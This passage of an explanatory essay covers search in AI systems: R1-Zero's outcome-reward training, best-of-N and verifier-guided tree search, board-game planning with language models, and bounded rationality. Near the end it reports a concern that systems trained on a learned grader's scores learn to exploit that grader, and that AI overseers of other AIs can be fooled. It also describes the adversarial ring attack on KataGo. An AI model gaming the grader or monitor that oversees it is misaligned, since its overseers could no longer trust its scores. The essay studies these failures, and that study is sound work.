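DeepSeek's researchers did not rule out these methods, and they accepted that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists. rStar-Math shows that the training loop can work under narrower conditions. All its training problems had known answers, every step included runnable code, and its models were far smaller than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put MCTS back into reinforcement learning for reasoning.

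### Trying and backtracking inside one text

DeepSeek's alternative was to reward only the outcome. To train a model called R1-Zero, the researchers had it write 16 complete solutions to each question. A simple rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the model's code against tests. The training method then calculated how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group:

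advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 point, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. Nothing scores the steps in between. (There was also a small complication, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.)

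During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its solutions grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. Nobody had shown it how to do any of this, although its original training text from the web may have included similar reasoning by other models. Other research groups soon adopted the approach.

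DeepSeek's researchers describe the result as better "in-context search". The strongest support for that description comes from an earlier, much simpler experiment. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a game like the Game of 24, but with a varying target number. They ran simple search programs on 500,000 puzzles and recorded every step, including dead ends and backtracking. One small language model learned from these records, only 57 percent of which reached a solution. Another learned from 500,000 solutions that contained no mistakes.

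The model trained on the mistakes solved 51 percent of new puzzles, and the other solved 26 percent. After further training that rewarded correct answers, models trained on mistakes solved 36 percent of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the original search programs could solve. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), trained the model on its own failed searches joined to the correct next steps.

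These models were clearly searching. They wrote down each set of remaining numbers in a fixed format, so the researchers could list the states a model had visited and compare them with those an ordinary search program visits. It is harder to tell whether R1-Zero searches, because its reasoning is free text. Its more frequent use of "wait" shows that it wrote more reflective passages, but not that it compared several lines of reasoning and chose the best. It has no separate record of what it has tried, such as MCTS's visit counts. DeepSeek also reports that R1 sometimes reasons at excessive length about simple questions.

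The written steps may not justify the answer, even when it is correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and that drawing more samples does not remove the problem.

"Selective search" still seems a fair description of much of this reasoning, if the term means trying some lines and dropping others on fallible judgement. A chess network without search can do only as much computation as its fixed number of layers allows. A language model can get past this limit by reading what it has written and continuing from there. Late in its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per solution.

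### Both kinds of search in board games

Board games allow a cleaner test because good estimates of a move's value are available. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model entirely on games written as text. It learned to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. For chess, Stockfish provided the estimates used in training.

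For external search, a separate MCTS program called the model at each position. As in MuZero, the search used the model's predictions instead of the game's rules.

| MCTS visits per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The scale is based on Stockfish's ratings in fast games. The model with MCTS would be too slow to play such games, so only the differences between the rows are very informative. The 286-point gain required far fewer visits than AlphaZero used.

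For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on small minimax trees written out as text. The model then wrote its own tree before choosing a move, without using an outside program. In one position, it first ranked a losing or drawing move highest, but after writing out the three best-looking lines one step further, it found the only winning move. Its rating rose as the researchers asked for larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. Of the trees it wrote, 99.6 percent had the requested shape.

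The experiment doesn't show which kind of search is better. The researchers stopped the internal-search games once one side was far ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. Both kinds of search worked, however, and both used value estimates learned from Stockfish. Schultz and colleagues say it is an open question how to build good value functions for general conversation, and DeepSeek reported a similar difficulty.

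### Parallel attempts

A simpler way to use more computation is to have the model solve the whole problem several times and have a program pick the most common final answer. This requires no grader. With 16 attempts, it raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. The method works only when answers are short enough to match against each other, and it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong.

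The program can also use best-of-N, which returns the attempt that a grader scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default method for improving a model's answers without retraining the model.

Tree search has had trouble beating it. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared the two on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and the step grader designed for it.

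| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common of 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, by the grader's score for the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping the best four partial solutions | 71.9% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Always expanding the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers right | 79.8% |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8, but both generated considerably more text. A perfect grader choosing among the same eight answers would have gained 8.4 points over a simple vote (last row), but the real one gained only 1.3. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search relies on those early scores, which best-of-N can ignore.

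It is not publicly known how far the leading models of 2026 use these methods. Their developers publish few details about how many attempts a model makes before it answers, how a program chooses among them, or whether the system searches an explicit tree. For most of its mathematics problems, OpenAI used a single prompt per problem, but that prompt could have started one long chain of reasoning or thousands of parallel ones.

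### How a wider search finds worse answers

Best-of-N has a weakness that gets worse with more attempts. Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts are right and get a score of 8 from the grader. Nearly all the others are wrong and get 5, but one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong answer that happens to fool the grader and gets 10. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the N attempts include at least one right answer and none of the fooling kind, which has a probability of

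0.999^N − 0.799^N

| Attempts | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The grader scores 99.9 percent of attempts correctly, but when the program chooses from 1,000 attempts, it usually returns a wrong answer. Picking the highest score from so many attempts finds the grader's flaw automatically, whereas Wang and colleagues' adversary had to look for KataGo's.

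OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported this pattern early. Accuracy rose as the number of attempts per problem increased to 400, then fell. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a larger effect with a 3-billion-weight model and a grader trained on human preferences.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy with 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
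| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

They reduced the damage by penalizing answers that looked unlike the model's usual ones, since a grader is least reliable on unfamiliar text. With this correction, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 attempts was 81.1 percent, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent.

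Gui and colleagues show that such declines depend much more on the grader's rare, extreme errors than on its average accuracy. If the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for good and bad answers, more attempts keep helping. If very large errors are common enough, best-of-N eventually does no better than picking an attempt at random. In 65 combinations of task and grader, the researchers found few declines, all in code-writing tasks. But those tests used only 32 attempts per problem, so a flaw that affects one attempt in 1,000 would rarely show up.

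Tree search applies the grader at every step, so a grading mistake can also remove the right answer before the model has finished writing it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent attempts that produced the same number of finished solutions. A problem counted as solved if any solution was right. Beam search solved 7 percentage points more of the hardest MATH problems with one finished solution, but 24 points fewer with 32. In at least 77 percent of its failures, the search had found one or more partial solutions that could have led to the right answer, but the grader had discarded them all.

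In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) give a statistical reason. When hopeless partial solutions far outnumber good ones, the highest score is likely to go to a hopeless one that the grader overrated by chance. They therefore keep a varied set of high-scoring partial solutions instead of simply the top few. This improved searches with the same grader by an average of 17 to 35 percent.

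Replacing the learned grader with tests helps only as far as the tests are reliable. Suppose a model writes correct code 20 percent of the time, and the tests accept all correct programs and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 percent, however many attempts it is allowed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that when accepting a wrong program carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below 10.

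According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often than those of weaker models. Adding more language models as judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots.

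## Satisficers, bounded optimisers or maximisers: how to describe these systems

A program that keeps writing code until one version passes its tests is satisficing in Herbert Simon's narrow sense, because it accepts the first option that meets a set threshold. AlphaProof does the same when it stops at the first proof that Lean accepts. Chess and Go programs are harder to classify. In Simon's terms, they are sensible procedures. Later writers have compared them with the best possible program for a given machine, or treated them as players that we should expect to find the best move.

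### Do chess and Go programs satisfice?

Simon's broader term, procedural rationality, fits these programs well because they choose moves through appropriate deliberation. Simon regarded the mathematics of computation as a theory of procedural rationality because it compares methods by how much work they need. Many advances in chess programs have reduced the work needed to choose a move. Alpha-beta search, for example, finds the same move as minimax with far less work.

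The term also helps explain failures. Simon wrote that we can't predict what a mind will do in a complicated situation unless we know what information it has, how it represents the situation and which algorithms it can use. To explain why KataGo loses its rings of stones, we need to know how its network judges groups and what it learned from self-play, not just the rules of Go.

Calling a system a satisficer is a narrower claim than calling it a bounded searcher, because a satisficer must have an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough. Simon reported that expert chess players form and revise such a standard for a position, and stop searching when they find a move that meets it.

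Alpha-beta search does something similar inside the tree. It rejects a move as soon as it finds a reply good enough to rule that move out, without looking for the best reply. But the threshold comes from the search itself and rules out only moves that could not be best, so the result is still exact.

Stockfish's riskier pruning rules accept a reply as good enough on weaker evidence, so its search only approximates the maximum. Stockfish still plays the move with the highest score it has found, and it does not stop searching when it finds an adequate move.

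MCTS has no such threshold. It plays the most visited move, and makes more visits if it has more time. In both methods the search usually ends when time runs out, whereas a satisficer stops as soon as it finds a good enough move.

Chess programs satisfice in Simon's broader sense, which includes optimising a simplified problem, but so does almost any program whose full problem is too hard to solve. It is clearer to call them procedurally rational and to keep "satisficing" for programs like AlphaProof that stop at a threshold. However, "procedurally rational" sets no standard for how good a procedure should be or when it should stop.

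### What a computation is worth

In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search by estimating how much each calculation would improve its decision. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned this approach into a working algorithm. In outline,

value of a computation = expected score of the move chosen afterwards − expected score of the move the program would choose now − cost of the computation

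Suppose a program expects to score 0.60 with move A and 0.50 with move B. It can search either move further, and each search is equally likely to produce either of two new estimates. (The numbers are invented.)

| Computation | New estimate for that move | Score of the move it would then play | Average | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A further | 0.65 or 0.55 | 0.65 or 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
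| Search B further | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Searching A would make the estimate of A more accurate, but the program would play A either way, so the search is worth nothing. Searching B might change the choice, and is worthwhile if the computation it uses is worth less than 0.10. The program repeats this comparison after every search and moves when no further search is worth the computation.

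At Othello, Russell and Wefald's program clearly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining far fewer positions. It valued each step as if it were the last, an assumption they showed does not always hold. If one step could raise B only to 0.58 but two could raise it to 0.66, the program would assign no value to the first step and might stop too soon.

The usual rules for choosing which moves to simulate in MCTS come from a problem about slot machines, or "bandits". A gambler wants to find the best of several machines without losing much money on the others. Trying a bad machine costs the gambler money, but simulating a bad move takes a program no more computation than simulating a good one. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) argues that bandit rules therefore avoid low-rated moves too much. The rules also don't determine when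 to stop, because they are based on an endless series of trials.

Hay and colleagues modified a Go program called Pachi so that it chose which simulations to run using an upper limit on their value. When more simulations weren't worth running, the program saved them for later turns. On a 9×9 board, this version won up to 64 percent of its games against a version that used a bandit rule, with the largest advantage at about 10,000 simulations per move. The new method applied only to the choice among moves in the current position, because Hay and colleagues had nothing better than the bandit rule for positions further down the tree.

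A program has to estimate the value of a computation from its own beliefs, so this method doesn't correct overconfidence. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. If KataGo is 99 percent sure of winning, perfect information could add at most 0.01 to its expected score. The Go experiment worked well with a penalty of one millionth per simulation. That penalty would limit KataGo to an average of 10,000 visits, but KataGo lost most of its games against the ring attack even with 10 million visits.

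### The best program for a given machine

Working out which calculation is most valuable also takes time, and it can be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore proposed judging whole programs instead of single calculations. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

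best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

E is the set of situations the program may face, each with its probability, and V is the average result it achieves in them. For chess, M might be an ordinary computer, E might be tournament games against a population of grandmasters, and V might be the expected number of points.

The best program can change with the machine and the deadline. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures: a quick one that takes 2 seconds and produces an answer of quality 0.2, a medium one (5 seconds, 0.5) and a slow one (7 seconds, 0.7). When the deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has finished. Their deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The table adds two known deadlines for comparison.

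| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Random deadline (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but under the random deadline the medium one does better because it is more likely to finish. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure would do better, averaging 0.455 against 0.375 for the medium one.

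Russell and Subramanian criticised Simon's work on satisficing because it described how people and organisations decide but offered no general standard for designing a program. Simon had already considered a similar way to turn a practical procedure into an optimal one, by adding a cost of computation and calculating the best time to stop. He accepted that this was formally possible, but thought the important change was still the one from describing the best solution to devising a workable way of making reasonable choices.

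Both sides therefore judge procedures rather than single moves, and they disagree mainly about whether "the best procedure" is a useful standard. A program that meets this standard may itself satisfice. For one class of tasks, Russell and Subramanian built a program that runs longer and longer procedures until an answer reaches a set aspiration level. They proved that, on a machine faster by a constant factor, this program does at least as well as any other once the task is complex enough.

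Bounded optimality is easy to define for chess, but nobody knows how to tell whether a program achieves it. Russell and Subramanian imagined a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, which could hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which.

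Past versions of Stockfish were not the best possible programs for their hardware, since newer versions beat them on the same hardware. Even Stockfish 18 fell short of this standard, because version 19 beat it. Such comparisons can't show that the newest version is the best possible, because a better program may still be possible.

Which program is best also depends on the opponents it faces. Repeated training against adversaries made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker in normal play. The undefended version would score 50 percent against an ordinary opponent of equal strength, and the defended version would score about 35 percent against the same opponent. The undefended version wins only about 3 percent of its games against the original ring attack. If the defended version wins 95 percent of such games, it is the better program only when more than about one opponent in seven uses the attack.

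Bounded optimality differs from playing as close to perfectly as possible, because a program facing fallible opponents may score more points by choosing the drawn position that is hardest for them to defend.

### Predicting a player from its goal

An opponent usually wants to know what a program will do, not whether a better one could exist. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to explain three ways to predict this. From the physical stance, one traces the effects of electricity through the machine. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that every part works as intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a player that wants to win and predicts that it will make the most rational move given its information.

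Dennett thought the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the computer much like an intelligent human. This committed him only to the view that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer produced useful predictions, not that it really had them. The same person could take the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the machine.

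Dennett also recognised that the method fails if the program has a weakness in its design, or if the person can't work out the best move. The second problem has become much worse since 1971. Stockfish is now so much better than people at finding the best moves that a person has little hope of predicting its play this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considered a similar problem in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). In his example, a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster and would guess the same move for either of them in any given position. Believing that Kasparov is better lets the weak player predict that Kasparov will win, but doesn't help predict either grandmaster's moves.

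Yudkowsky compares this to riding with a friend who is driving to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but can confidently predict the destination because the friend wants to reach the airport and knows the city. Where Dennett would predict a chess program's next move, this approach predicts the result of the game, which requires no skill at chess.

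### Efficiency depends on the observer

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains when an observer should defer to a stronger player. A player is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't think of a strategy that would serve the player's goals better. It is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. Yudkowsky compares this to share prices, which may be wrong even though an ordinary investor can't reliably predict which way they will move.

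Almost anyone watching a modern chess program should therefore treat it as efficient in almost any game. If it makes a move that looks strange, they should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

KataGo's games against the ring attack are an exception. In the game described earlier, KataGo repeatedly failed to play a simple move that would have saved its ring. Someone who assumes good play would expect KataGo to save the ring, or would conclude that the ring was safe. Someone who knows how the network misjudges rings would expect KataGo to play elsewhere, as it did. Bounded optimality doesn't predict any single move, because it concerns a program's average results.

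Yudkowsky could reply that efficiency is always relative to a particular observer. Arbital makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think, and denies that chess programs have reached the point where every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a character points out that even if other masters can exploit a chess master's weaknesses, a club player may not be able to detect them. On this view, KataGo could be efficient relative to most Go players but stop being efficient relative to anyone who learned the ring attack, even though the program hadn't changed. That group could be large, since *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' own summary, describes the attack as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

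The reply preserves the definition, but the definition must specify the kind of position as well as the observer. A near-beginner might have found the move that would have saved the ring, but if they deferred to KataGo, they would have wrongly rejected it because KataGo had not played it. Even relative to a beginner, KataGo is efficient only in the kinds of positions that usually arise.

Yudkowsky's story illustrates this with an imaginary arrow for every chess position, showing which of two players would probably choose the better move there, and by how much. If one player is clearly stronger, perhaps 90 percent of the arrows point to that player, who usually wins because ordinary games pass mostly through those positions. An adversary wins by steering the game into positions where the arrows point the other way.

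In the comments on the Arbital article, one reader objects that few conclusions about advanced AI require an assumption as strong as efficiency. The reply is that efficiency is often stronger than an argument needs, but that a program that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess. KataGo is a counterexample to the same claim about Go, unless the claim covers only ordinary positions. It is far stronger than any professional in normal games, yet people who know how to attack it can predict that it will overrate its chances when a ring of its stones is threatened.

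### How far board games generalise

Board games are among the easiest settings in which to look for the best action. The program knows the rules, gets an exact result at the end of every game, and can practise easily. AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself, while a company can't try out millions of pricing policies. Simon pointed out that chess has far fewer possibilities than life, and that perfect choice is out of reach even in chess. This is strong evidence that people and machines can't compute the best action in most harder problems.

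Superhuman play is much weaker evidence that selective search will work as well outside games. MuZero's learned model became unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and language models have had trouble judging partial solutions written in ordinary language.

Chess also has a well-defined best result, because one player's gain is the other's loss. This means a program's distance from perfect play is well defined, even though nobody can measure it. Simon contrasted this kind of certainty about the best result with markets supplied by only a few firms, where each firm's most profitable decision depends on what the others decide. He called this problem, which Antoine Cournot had identified more than a century earlier, a permanent scandal of economic theory. Firms in such a market may have no single best choice against which their decisions could be judged.

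A theory of good search covers only part of rational behaviour, because people who face uncertainty outside games can do more than think. Simon's examples include collecting better data, holding spare stock, buying insurance and looking for new options when all the known ones are risky. Chess players can't insure themselves against a bad evaluation or invent a new kind of move.

These programs' failures may generalise better than their successes. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a large margin, and Go players are always trying to beat each other, so its average results should have been a good guide to its worst ones. When KataGo proved exploitable, they concluded that many other systems probably were too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) extends the concern to AI systems that oversee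 other AI systems. A system trained on a learned model's scores may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The best-of-N experiments with language models are separate evidence for this concern, because choosing among more answers eventually favoured those the grader had overrated.

However, the attack on KataGo depended on the researchers being able to play an unchanging copy of the program as often as they liked. In the forum thread *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, one commenter suggested that a human professional might also show a repeatable blind spot if someone could replay games against them millions of times. Nobody can run that experiment, so the attack doesn't show that machines have more such blind spots than people. But anyone with a copy of a program can test it repeatedly, so the comparison with people offers little reassurance about other software.
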